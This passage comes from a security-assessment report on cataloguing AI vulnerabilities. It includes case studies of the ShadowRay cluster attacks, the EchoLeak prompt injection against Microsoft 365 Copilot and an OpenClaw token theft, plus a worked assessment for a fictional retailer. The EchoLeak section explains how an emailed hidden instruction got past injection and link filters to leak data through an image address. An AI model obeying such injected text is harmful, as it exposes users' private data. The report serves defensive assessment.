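If a new version halves the success rate to 1%, the chance is still 63%. To get it below 10%, the retailer would need a success rate of about 0.1%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures, so the true chance could be higher. The retailer should therefore record how many attempts it made in each test and limit how many a customer can make.

An attack developed on one model may also work on similar models and on other applications built on the same model. The supplier of a chatbot may not say which model it uses, so a customer can't always tell whether a published jailbreak affects the product. A complete record would have to list every affected application, and the list could change whenever a supplier switched models. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a reporting system for AI flaws, notes that coordination is particularly hard when a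 flaw affects several AI systems.

**No patch ends the problem.** Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes a vulnerability, from a mitigation, which reduces the harm. Most of the defences described above are mitigations. If the retailer's tracking system offers only "open" and "closed", someone will eventually close a prompt injection finding after an upgrade. The system needs a third status that records the attack's measured success rate, the remaining harm and the date of the next test.

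### Whether AI needs its own catalogue of attacks

Lai and Spring argue that AI is a type of software, so developers should start with existing security practices. They think AI engineers have neglected these practices. They want AI flaws to have CVE identifiers, and models and their data to appear in software bills of materials. Spring made this case again in a talk called "AI Systems Are Software Systems" at the VulnCon conference in 2026.

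Lai and Spring's main argument is that someone who wants to change a model's answers can either alter its inputs or break into the server and change the answers there. The second method may be easier if the server has a known vulnerability, so they say that attacks specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure.

In its notes on AI weaknesses in CWE, MITRE says that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from common weaknesses found in all kinds of software. It also thinks the AI community overstates the importance of the difference between instructions and data. CWE describes insecure behaviour, which can come from code, configuration or training.

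Needing more than CVE isn't unusual. Spring and colleagues found that only one of the ten entries in OWASP's list of web security risks overlapped with CVE. Web developers were using OWASP and CWE for problems without CVE records long before chatbots became common.

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, call AI vulnerabilities fundamentally different from traditional ones. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE and CWE suit fixed flaws in code but not systems whose behaviour depends on data and changes over time, and it proposes a global database for AI vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues leave open whether the two kinds of vulnerability are fundamentally different.

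The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lai and Spring accept that some AI problems remain after ordinary security work, and that inputs designed to fool a classifier differ in practice from ordinary bad input. Bieringer and colleagues model their reporting scheme on CVE, and want unique identifiers and an organisation with a role like that of the CNAs.

Lai and Spring are right that the retailer should fix an exposed server before it tests unusual jailbreaks. But their argument is weaker for a public chatbot with tools. Any customer can send text to the retailer's model, so an attacker may find it easier to type a message than to break into a server. The retailer should test this chatbot for prompt injection without waiting to fix every ordinary flaw.

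Without ATLAS, the retailer would still learn about prompt injection and altered images from CWE. But none of the 17 weaknesses in CWE's AI view specifically covers poisoned training data, copying a model through queries, or a hidden instruction in a template.

In 2020, Spring and colleagues compared CWE with a list of 11 deliberate attacks on machine learning, compiled by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard. They found a matching CWE entry for only one of the attacks and suggested that CWE needed at least ten more entries. MITRE has since added three AI-specific entries, all about generative models' prompts, output or settings.

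The retailer therefore needs a catalogue of attack methods, and could use either ATLAS or NIST's taxonomy, which both cover poisoning and extraction. ATLAS is the better main list for this assistant because MITRE updates it monthly and it includes many techniques for agents.

### Alternatives and supplements to ATLAS

NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, organises attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its development or use, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Its March 2025 edition added an index that gives each attack an identifier. Vassilev says the index lets people refer to attacks precisely and could help companies build tools that check compliance.

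The five families correspond roughly as follows:

| Family | ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Evasion (NISTAML.022) |
| Poisoned training data | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Data Poisoning (NISTAML.013) and Backdoor Poisoning (NISTAML.023) |
| Extraction through queries | Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024) | Model Extraction (NISTAML.031) and Data Extraction (NISTAML.038) |
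| Prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Prompt Injection (NISTAML.018) and Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015) |
| Jailbreaks | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | No separate entry; closest is Prompt Injection (NISTAML.018) |

NIST's index lists prompt injection (NISTAML.018) under four goals: making a system unavailable, corrupting its output, exposing private data, and misusing the model. A finding that contains only the number doesn't show which of these happened, so the retailer should add the goal.

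The taxonomy is most useful for choosing defences, because it describes the research behind each one and how attackers have beaten it. It doesn't include guidance on how much risk an organisation should accept.

OWASP publishes shorter lists for developers, including a Top 10 for language-model applications and another for AI agents. A list of ten is easy to teach new developers, but it leaves out less common attacks by design. OWASP also has an *AI Security and Privacy Guide*, which describes common attacks and recommended controls. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining the guide with a source such as ATLAS.

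The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, comes closest to a CVE list for AI. Each entry has an identifier and a description. The categories cover ethics and performance as well as security, so an entry may describe a fault in a particular model that involves no attacker. For example, one report from 2025 describes a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, and whose rating of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" depended on the country.

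AVID's size is unclear. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its website, while Bieringer and colleagues report more than 1,500 entries as of July 2026. The larger number may include records that the website doesn't display. Until someone explains the difference, the retailer should use AVID to look for known problems with its model but shouldn't take an empty result as reassurance.

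The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a March 2026 count of 1,366 incidents, based on 5,499 reports. Many involved no attacker, as when a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Volunteers and researchers can label incidents by cause and type of harm, but most entries lack these labels, so the database is hard to filter.

It can still help the retailer imagine what might go wrong. A search for chatbots that gave customers false information may turn up problems that a security catalogue leaves out.

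| Source | Best use for the retailer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Choosing attacks to test | No affected versions or success rates |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Comparing defences | The 2025 edition can't cover newer attacks |
| OWASP lists | Training developers | Only the most important risks |
| AVID | Looking up a particular model | Unclear coverage, and many entries aren't about security |
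| AI Incident Database | Finding examples of harm | Depends on news coverage, with few technical labels |

These sources are hard to combine automatically. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and flaws, including ATLAS's case studies, and found that only four link to CVE. They also found that people using the team's reporting scheme classified incidents consistently, but a language model such as ChatGPT was of limited use for this. The European standards body ETSI chose the scheme as the basis for a standard, which could eventually make the databases easier to connect.

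### Research on threats missing from ATLAS

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, looked for threats that ATLAS doesn't cover. They collected 93 threats, of which 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They used a system of AI agents to extract the attackers' methods, the vulnerabilities and the affected stages of development from more than 300 articles. They also examined 854 machine-learning code repositories.

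The study reports several threats that ATLAS does not cover, including the theft of models through commercial language-model services and the leakage of training data that a model has memorised. In a third, the attacker repeatedly asks a model which of two inputs it prefers and uses the answers to improve an attack. According to the study, larger and better-calibrated models can be more vulnerable to this because their comparisons give the attacker better information.

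The gap is probably smaller than this list suggests. ATLAS has had a technique for extracting a model through queries since 2021, and it also has one for data leakage from language models. The study drew on the real-world incidents in ATLAS, so some of the "missing" threats may have a technique there but no case study. The July 2026 version of ATLAS also describes automated jailbreaks, including methods that use software to improve a prompt over many attempts. The preference-based attack is a better candidate for a new entry, because it gives the attacker a different source of information.

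The study also lists GPT-2 as a convolutional neural network, a design used mainly for images. GPT-2 is a language model and uses a different design, the transformer. An error this basic makes it risky to rely on the study's ranking of the most frequently attacked types of model without checking its classifications.

Its results for code repositories support Lai and Spring. The most common problems were denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. A company could find many of these through CVE and CWE without an AI catalogue.

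ATLAS's labels also create gaps. ATLAS marks Evade AI Model as relevant only to predictive AI, but a chatbot that accepts photos is generative. Vassilev and colleagues report that models combining text and images aren't necessarily harder to fool, and that altering only the image can be enough to fool them. If the retailer adds photo uploads and filters ATLAS for generative and agentic systems, the filter will hide Evade AI Model, the technique the retailer most needs to consider.

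The retailer can reduce such gaps by comparing its list of ATLAS techniques with NIST's index once a year. It should also add to the list any attack its own testers discover, even if no catalogue has a number for it.

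## Three attacks traced through all four catalogues

Attackers or researchers got into three AI systems, one through an open network port, one through an email and one through a link. All three flaws have CVE records, but the records helped customers to very different degrees.

### ShadowRay: attacks on open Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source framework, maintained by Anyscale, that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines. The retailer might have Ray without having chosen it, because vLLM can use it to run a model too large for one machine. Ray's dashboard has an interface for submitting jobs, and a job can be any program. The security company Oligo Security explains that Ray didn't check who was submitting a job, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over the network could run code on the cluster.

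Anyscale regards this as intended behaviour. Ray is designed to run the code it receives, and its documentation tells users to keep clusters inside a controlled network. But many ready-made configurations set the dashboard to accept connections from every network the machine was on, which could include the internet. The industry experts Oligo spoke to didn't know the job interface existed.

Attackers used it to install cryptocurrency miners and keep remote control of the machines. The compromised clusters also held database passwords and access tokens for OpenAI, Stripe, Slack and Hugging Face. With a Hugging Face token, an attacker could replace a company's published model and reach everyone who downloads it.

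*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second, larger campaign, in which attackers used Ray's scheduler to run malware on every machine in a cluster, then used the clusters to attack others. The malware took only about 60% of the processing power so that owners were less likely to notice, and it checked a GitLab page for updates every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the page on 5 November 2025, but the attackers had moved to GitHub by 10 November.

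Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Only some of these servers were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, and some were honeypots, machines that researchers set up to attract attackers.

*New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, August 2026) attributes the second campaign to a criminal group called TeamPCP. In July 2025 a compromised Ray cluster had downloaded malware from a domain that TeamPCP's GitHub account later listed as its official website. The evidence doesn't settle whether TeamPCP is a new name for the earlier attackers or a group that worked closely with them. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* reports that two alleged TeamPCP members were arrested in Australia.

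By March 2026 TeamPCP was also attacking software suppliers. Its targets included Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, and LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to language models. The group could therefore have attacked a company through a software update even if the company had kept its Ray clusters off the internet.

### What the CVE record for Ray said

According to Oligo, three sets of researchers reported five flaws in Ray in late 2023. Anyscale fixed four in version 2.8.1 and disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), came out on 28 November. The earliest attack Oligo found dates from 5 September, 12 weeks earlier, so even a company that read every new CVE record would have learned of the flaw too late to prevent that attack.

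The record is tagged "disputed" and gives the supplier's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray isn't meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. MITRE entered "n/a" for the supplier, product and version, and mentioned versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 only in the description. A person could understand the description, but a scanner looking for product data in the original record would have found none.

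CISA's Vulnrichment programme later added the two versions in machine-readable form, along with a severity score of 9.8. On 29 March 2024, CISA answered the SSVC question about exploitation with "poc", meaning that exploit code existed but CISA had no evidence of attacks. Oligo had reported thousands of compromised servers that month. The answer was still "poc" in the December 2025 version of the record, after the second campaign.

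A team that waits for a KEV entry might also have left this flaw alone. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a page from a vulnerability-tracking service, gives an EPSS probability of 92.2% but shows that the flaw isn't in the KEV catalogue. It may be missing because CISA adds a flaw only when there is a clear remedy. Under the retailer's ordering rule, the EPSS figure alone would set a three-day deadline for any cluster that outsiders can reach.

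Another Ray flaw did enter the KEV catalogue, on 17 August 2026. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), written on Anyscale's behalf, explains that a malicious web page could use a developer's browser to send commands to Ray on the developer's computer. Version 2.52.0 had fixed this nine months before the listing. Upgrading fully removes that flaw, but at the time it left the job interface open to anyone on the network unless the user also switched on authentication.

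### How the dispute affected scanners

Many scanners ignore disputed records, according to Oligo, which calls the result a "shadow vulnerability". The dispute also seems to have slowed the databases that scanners use. OSV had no entry for the flaw when Oligo checked. GitHub published its advisory, *ghsa-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023), on the same day as the CVE record, but the October 2024 version was still unreviewed and listed no affected packages. *CVE-2023-48022 ray* (2025) shows that Red Hat opened its tracking entry only in August 2025.

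GitHub reviewed its advisory on 30 September 2025, 22 months after publishing it. The reviewed version, which appears in OSV as *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), covers every release up to 2.49.2. A separate advisory for Python packages, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-517* (2026), followed in June 2026 and covers the same releases.

The sources still differ on which versions are affected. Suppose the retailer runs Ray 2.40.0. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a converted copy of the CVE record, lists only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, so it doesn't match the retailer's version. The copy of GitHub's advisory in the same database does match it, so the retailer's result depends on which entry its scanner reads.

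Upgrading can make the result more misleading. None of these entries covers version 2.50.0, but token authentication, which makes users present a secret before submitting a job, first became available in 2.52.0, according to Ray's documentation. The limit is probably 2.49.2 because that was the newest release at the time of GitHub's review. If so, moving from 2.49.2 to 2.50.0 would stop the scanner's warning but leave the dashboard as open as before. GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) is clearer about this than most because it says that no solution is available.

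Version 2.52.0 had authentication, but it was off by default. VulnCheck published a second record about this on 27 November 2025, with a score of 9.3. Within five days the record was withdrawn. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), MITRE had asked for it to be rejected under the CVE Program's dispute policy, because the default wasn't a valid vulnerability under the supplier's security model. The record also conflicted with CVE-2023-48022, according to a later note.

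An insecure default can normally qualify for a CVE identifier, but in this case the supplier's account of how customers should use the product counted for more. The older record for much the same problem remains public, but a customer who found only the rejected one could wrongly conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

Ray's documentation now says that authentication is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from 2.61. Its security guidance adds that tokens don't replace a controlled network. The retailer should therefore record whether authentication is on and which machines can reach the dashboard, since neither can be determined from the version number. Saglam points out that every machine inside the network boundary is in effect allowed to submit work, so the boundary should be as tight as possible.

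### The weakness type and attack techniques for Ray

NIST's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) classifies the weakness as CWE-918, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf. This doesn't fit Oligo's description, in which the attacker sends a job directly to Ray and Ray runs it without checking permission. That is closer to missing authorization (CWE-862).

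The request forgery label may have come from a neighbouring flaw. NIST's *CVE-2023-48023 Detail* describes a separate problem in the same two versions of Ray, which is request forgery. GitHub's reviewed advisory for the flaw used in the attack adds CWE-829, the use of functions from an untrusted source, but not CWE-862, missing authorization, so a company that searched for CWE-862 would not find the best-known attack on AI infrastructure.

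The CVE record does link to an ATLAS case study, AML.CS0023, which saves analysts from having to make the connection themselves. In ATLAS terms, the attacks Oligo describes form roughly this chain:

| What the attackers did | Tactic | Closest technique |
|---|---|---|
| Searched the internet for open dashboards | Reconnaissance | Active Scanning (AML.T0006) |
| Submitted a malicious job | Initial Access | Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) |
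| Collected passwords and tokens | Credential Access | Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055) |
| Kept a remote command line open | Command and Control | Reverse Shell (AML.T0072) |
| Mined cryptocurrency on the victim's machines | Impact | Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) |

The attackers wanted the expensive processors and useful passwords that AI clusters had, and none of these steps involved deceiving a model. ATT&CK also covers the case, but MITRE's *ShadowRay* describes only the first campaign and dates the last activity to March 2024.

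An assessor who relied on the NVD would have seen a critical score but could have dismissed the flaw because of the dispute or the two old version numbers. A CWE review of the retailer's own code would not have covered Ray. ATLAS would have shown that attackers look for open dashboards, but not whether the retailer had one. To find that out, somebody has to check the inventory for Ray and then try to connect to the dashboard from outside.

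### EchoLeak: an email that made an assistant leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, chats and files. In June 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, published EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions the attacker had written in the email.

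The injected text contained instructions for Copilot to put sensitive information into the address of an image in its reply. When the employee's application tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

Aim Labs had to get past several of Microsoft's protections against this. The instructions were worded as if for the employee, so the filter for prompt injection didn't detect them. The address was written in a form that the link filter missed. The request for the image passed through a Microsoft service that the application already trusted. Each protection worked against some attacks, but none limited what Copilot could read while an outsider's text was in its prompt.

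Aim Labs demonstrated EchoLeak as research, showing that a widely used assistant could leak data in this way. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the attack. Customers have to rely largely on Microsoft for this, because it runs the service.

Microsoft repaired the service on its own servers before the details became public. The record for CVE-2025-32711, also from June 2025, describes the flaw as AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3. Customers had nothing to install, so a company that sorts vulnerabilities by severity would find this one near the top but could do nothing about it.

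The record exists because Microsoft, unlike OpenAI, generally publishes CVE records for flaws on its own servers. The same attack on two competing assistants could therefore result in a record rated critical for one and no record for the other.

An NVD search is of limited use here because the retailer can search for Copilot by name but has no installed version to compare with a range of affected versions. The record is still useful because customers can learn from it which type of attack succeeded and ask the supplier what would stop a variation on it.

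Microsoft's phrase "AI command injection" points to CWE-77 and the more specific CWE-1427, which describe the flaw in how Copilot builds its prompt. The application also loaded an image from an address the model had written, which is closer to CWE-1426, unvalidated model output. Fixing this second flaw would have kept the data from leaving by this route even if the model still obeyed the email.

ATLAS has a technique for each stage. The email enters the material that Copilot searches (RAG Poisoning, AML.T0070), the instructions in it take effect when Copilot retrieves it (indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001), and the image carries the data out (LLM Response Rendering, AML.T0077). For the retailer, these techniques are the most useful part of the case, because its assistant also retrieves documents and displays replies. The retailer can check whether its chat window loads images from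 outside addresses and, if so, turn this off.

An assessor who used only CVE and the NVD would have marked EchoLeak as fixed. That would be correct for Copilot, but the assessor could miss the same design in the company's own assistant. With ATLAS alone, the assessor would have known to test for the attack, but not that Microsoft had confirmed the vulnerability in Copilot and fixed it.

### OpenClaw: a stolen token and an agent's permissions

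OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It can read messages, use websites and run commands. Sundar describes it as able to make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. Anyone who gains control of it can therefore use these abilities without breaking into anything else.

CVE-2026-25253 let attackers gain that control. OpenClaw has a control page that runs in a browser and connects to the gateway, the program that manages the agent. In versions before 2026.1.29, the page accepted the gateway's address from a link, connected to it without the user's confirmation, and sent the user's access token. An attacker could put their own server's address in a link and collect the token of anyone who clicked the link.

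With the token, the attacker could connect to the victim's real gateway and change the agent's settings, including those that required a person to approve commands. The attacker could then tell the agent to run a command on the victim's computer. Researchers showed that a single click could start this sequence.

The flaw is an ordinary web mistake. The attacker doesn't need a clever prompt, and a model that resisted every prompt injection would give no protection, because the commands appear to come from the agent's owner. The agent makes the flaw more damaging, since a token stolen from a page that only displayed the weather might be just a nuisance.

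The public record appeared at the start of February 2026, when the fixed version was already available. The record gives a clear version limit, so an inventory lookup works well if the inventory includes software that employees installed themselves. The severity score is 8.8, a point lower than Ray's, mainly because the victim must click a link.

CWE-669 fits the mistake because it covers moving a resource, in this case a token, to a place with a different level of trust. It isn't among the 17 entries in CWE's AI view, and none of those entries describes the flaw well. A reviewer who used only that view might have asked good questions about prompts and model output without looking at how the control page handled a link. The reviewer would still have been led to ask about unnecessary privileges (CWE-250), and removing those would have limited the harm.

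MITRE announced its investigation of OpenClaw on 9 February 2026. According to Sundar, the team mapped the incidents to ATLAS, diagrammed the order of the steps, and deduced which "chokepoint techniques" attackers rely on. A chokepoint is a step that many attacks share, so one defence there can stop several of them. The names of these techniques are in the accompanying incident report, not in Sundar's announcement.

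In the attack through CVE-2026-25253, such a defence would make sense at two steps, the change to the agent's settings (Modify AI Agent Configuration, AML.T0081) and the use of its tools (AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0053). Prompt injection can lead to the same two steps. If the user has to confirm, outside the agent, any change to its settings, and the agent runs under an account with few permissions, both attacks become much less useful.

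In the ATLAS entry for Lateral Movement, MITRE also describes agents as a valuable target for attackers already inside a network, because agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. The retailer should treat the token for an agent's control page like an administrator's password and include it among the secrets to change after an incident.

Criminals may not have exploited CVE-2026-25253, even though Sundar calls the cases that MITRE studied "incidents". ATLAS accepts realistic demonstrations as well as real attacks, and the public account of this flaw began with a demonstration.

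An assessor who used only CVE and the NVD would have stopped after the upgrade to 2026.1.29. The upgrade removes the flaw but leaves the agent with the same permissions, which the next flaw or malicious message could use. An assessor who used only ATLAS would have restricted the agent but might have left the old version running, where one click could still give an attacker its token.

### The three cases side by side

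| | ShadowRay | EchoLeak | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Job interface open to the network | Text in an email | Link that sends a token to the attacker |
| Evidence of real attacks | Yes, from September 2023 | None public; researchers demonstrated it | Researchers demonstrated it; MITRE also studied wider OpenClaw incidents |
| CVE record | 12 weeks after the first known attack, and disputed | After Microsoft's repair | After the corrected version |
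| Version data | Conflicting between databases | No version for customers to check | Clear limit at 2026.1.29 |
| Best-fitting weakness | CWE-862, though the record has CWE-918 | CWE-1427, with CWE-1426 | CWE-669, with CWE-250 for the harm |
| What ATLAS adds | The steps after the break-in | A test for other assistants that retrieve documents | Places to limit an agent after a break-in |
| Customer's main task | Close off the dashboard and switch on authentication | Check its own assistants for the same design | Upgrade and reduce the agent's permissions |

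The version lookup worked properly only for OpenClaw, which had a numbered release and an undisputed fix. For Ray, the retailer needs to check its network, and for Copilot it relies on the supplier.

Three cases can't show how often any of this happens. All three became well known and received CVE identifiers, so they provide no evidence about attacks that never got one. They are also easier to sort into catalogues now than they were at the time. In October 2023, attackers were already using the Ray flaw, but an assessor had no record of it and could have found it only by asking who could reach the dashboard.

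## A worked assessment of an AI deployment

Suppose the retailer has been piloting its support assistant with 500 customers and wants to open it to everyone on 15 December 2026. It starts the assessment on 1 December. The vulnerability records below are real, but the installed versions, test results and staff are invented.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Design documents and a list of what the assistant may do | System boundary, assumed attacker and outcomes to prevent |
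| 2. Inventory | Running machines, container images and contracts | SBOM that includes model files and hosted services |
| 3. Record lookup | Inventory | Matching records, with confirmed versions and a decision on whether attackers can reach each flaw |
| 4. Ranking | Matching records and exploitation data | A deadline for each flaw |
| 5. Weakness review | Source code and settings | Findings in the retailer's own code |
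| 6. Choice of ATLAS techniques | Scope, inventory and the latest ATLAS release | Attacks to test, with reasons for leaving others out |
| 7. Testing | Chosen attacks and a staging copy of the system | Success counts and logs |
| 8. Decision | All findings | A signed decision to launch, delay or restrict |
| 9. Repeat schedule | Findings and remaining risks | Dates and events that trigger another check |

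### Scope and inventory

The assessment covers the chat window, application, vector database, serving engine, model, tool server and connection to the hosted backup model. Another team assesses the warehouse system, but the account the tool server uses to reach it is in scope.

The assumed attacker has a customer account, can open more accounts, and knows which open-weight model the retailer uses. The retailer wants to prevent four outcomes: a customer seeing someone else's data, a refund for someone else's order, a stolen access key, and an outsider running code on its machines. Testers need this list to tell whether an odd reply counts as a failure.

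A tool then builds the inventory from the installed system. These are the entries that matter most here:

| Component | Installed version | Name for the search |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 0.7.3 | `pkg:pypi/vllm@0.7.3` |
| PyTorch | 2.5.1 | `pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1` |
| LangChain's core package | 1.2.4 | `pkg:pypi/langchain-core@1.2.4` |
| Parcelhook, a fictional package that reads couriers' tracking pages | 0.4.2 | `pkg:pypi/parcelhook@0.4.2` |
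| Language model | A safetensors file, with its commit and hash | None that finds vulnerabilities |
| Hosted backup model | The supplier's name for the version | None |

The retailer got PyTorch 2.5.1 without anyone there choosing it. According to a GitHub advisory reproduced by the security company Corgea, people who followed vLLM's installation manual got that version by default.

Software this old matches many records. The retailer has to follow the same steps for each record, but two are enough to illustrate them.

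### The PyTorch flaw

A search for PyTorch's PURL returns OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), which links the flaw to CVE-2025-32434 and to a GitHub identifier. The retailer therefore enters all three identifiers as one finding. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) reproduces the official record and the NVD's data. Both records list 2.6.0 as the first safe version, so 2.5.1 is affected.

The match could still fail in some tools. GitHub, which published the record as the CNA, put the whole range "< 2.6.0" into a field meant for a single version number. A scanner that looks for exactly "2.5.1" in that field won't find it.

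Upgrading to 2.6.0 would clear this finding but leave a similar one. In January 2026 another flaw, CVE-2026-24747, turned up in the same supposedly safe way of loading a model. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) says that a malicious file can corrupt memory and may run code, and gives 2.10.0 as the fixed version. A PURL search misses that entry because it lists the package as "pytorch" instead of "torch", but the search does find OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), which covers the same flaw under the right package name.

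The retailer therefore needs PyTorch 2.10.0 or later. Each vLLM release specifies a PyTorch version, so in practice the retailer has to upgrade vLLM. An earlier vLLM upgrade might have wrongly reassured the retailer. According to Corgea's copy of the advisory, the developers had fixed a flaw in vLLM by switching on PyTorch's safe loading option, which didn't work before PyTorch 2.6.0.

Next, the retailer checks whether an outsider's file can reach the faulty function. It can't on the production server, because the retailer has set the engine to accept only safetensors files. But one developer has a script that loads files in the older format from a public hub, so anyone who publishes a model there could run code on the developer's machine if the script loads it. The retailer records the flaw as a separate finding for each machine because the two need different deadlines.

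The old version of PyTorch also exposes other packages. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1839* describes a flaw in Transformers, a library for using and training language models, that mainly affects systems with PyTorch below 2.6. The faulty code loads files saved during training. The retailer doesn't train models, so it marks the flaw as unreachable.

A supplier's statement can settle such questions, but only for that supplier's products. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434* states that the PyTorch flaw affects none of the company's supported products. The statement doesn't cover a copy of PyTorch that the retailer installed itself on a Red Hat machine.

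PyTorch's *Security Policy* warns that the library's features for spreading work across machines accept connections from anywhere and run what they receive without checks. PyTorch's developers don't count this as a vulnerability, so it won't appear in any search. If the retailer runs the model on several machines, it has to confirm that nothing else on the network can connect to the ports these features use.

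### The LangChain flaw

LangChain saves objects such as chat messages as text and rebuilds them later. It marks its own objects with the key "lc". In the affected versions, if a customer's data contained the same key, LangChain would treat that data as one of its own objects. An object of the type "secret" makes LangChain fetch the environment variable it names, and many applications keep their access keys in environment variables.

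MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) is the official record for this flaw, CVE-2025-68664. It covers versions before 0.3.81 and versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5, so the retailer's version, 1.2.4, is affected.

The record lists the product as "langchain", but the faulty code is in the package langchain-core. If the retailer upgrades langchain-core to 1.2.5 but still has version 1.2.0 of the separate langchain package, a scanner that applies the range to the wrong package would still report the vulnerability. GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), a copy of LangChain's advisory, lists the correct package.

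The advisory also lists twelve ways of using LangChain that make an application vulnerable. One is `RunnableWithMessageHistory`, which the retailer uses to keep track of each chat. Customers can send only plain text, so they can't submit the dangerous structure directly. But they can try to make the model produce it in its response, which LangChain's developers describe as the most common route, so the retailer should treat the flaw as reachable.

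The retailer can confirm this on the staging copy by creating an environment variable with a harmless, unique value, editing a model response to include a structure that names the variable, and checking whether the value appears when LangChain restores the chat. In this example, the value appears. The retailer repeats the test after the upgrade, when the value should no longer appear.

The pilot has been running with a real key for the hosted model, and the upgrade won't help if that key has already been stolen. The retailer should therefore replace the key and search the saved chats for the "secret" structure.

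Version 1.2.5 isn't the right target either. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026) describes a later flaw in the same code, which LangChain fixed in 1.3.3. GitLab lists it as CVE-2026-44843, with a severity of 8.2. An application is exposed only if all four of these conditions hold:

- It accepts structured data, such as JSON, from outsiders.
- It doesn't convert that data to a harmless form first.
- The outsider's nested data survives in LangChain's inputs or outputs.
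- The application uses a feature that later rebuilds objects from that data.

The retailer's chat doesn't meet the first condition, so an attacker probably can't exploit this flaw. The retailer should still upgrade straight to version 1.3.3, because it also blocks a way to bypass the check for secrets, and one upgrade is less work than two. LangChain is retiring `RunnableWithMessageHistory` as part of this fix, so the retailer should plan to replace it.

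### A component with no records

The retailer searches for Parcelhook in the CVE list, the NVD, OSV and GitHub's database and finds nothing. It first checks that the search works by looking up PyTorch with the same tool on the same day. It also searches for the package's former names and the name of its code repository.

If the search works, the retailer knows that nobody has published a record under those names. How reassuring this is depends on how likely somebody would have been to find and record a flaw. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Parcelhook has a serious flaw. If one person maintains the package and few people use it, perhaps only 10% of serious flaws in such packages ever get a record. The chance that Parcelhook has a flaw, given the empty search, is then:

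(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47%

The search has barely changed the estimate. For a popular package in which researchers would have recorded 80% of serious flaws, the same calculation gives 17%. The percentages are guesses, but they show why an empty result is much stronger evidence when the software is well studied.

The retailer therefore needs other evidence. Parcelhook is small enough for a developer to read in a day. It also needs little access, so the retailer can run it in a container that holds no keys and can connect only to the couriers' websites.

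### Ranking the flaws

Suppose the retailer finds none of these flaws on CISA's or VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities, and EPSS gives each of them a low probability. The ordering rule then produces these deadlines:

| Flaw and location | Outsider can reach it | Serious permissions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain on the application server | Yes, through the model's response | Yes, it exposes keys | 4 December, because exploit code is public |
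| PyTorch on the developer's machine | Yes, by publishing a model | Yes, it runs code | 4 December, because exploit code may be public |
| PyTorch on the production server | No | Yes | Next regular update |

A ranking by severity alone would instead put the production server's PyTorch before LangChain, because the first PyTorch flaw scores 9.8 under CVSS 3.1 and the LangChain flaw scores 9.3.

CISA's answer on exploitation should be recorded with its date. For the first PyTorch flaw the answer is "none", but CISA gave it 18 minutes after the record was published in April 2025, and the record shows no later answer. GCVE shows a more recent EPSS probability of 0.43%, for 6 June 2026. For the second PyTorch flaw, NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) labels one of its links "Exploit", which is enough reason to choose the shorter deadline.

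### Weakness review and four attacks to test

For the weakness review, developers check the application and tool server against the CWE questions. They find that the tool server's database account can delete orders (CWE-250).

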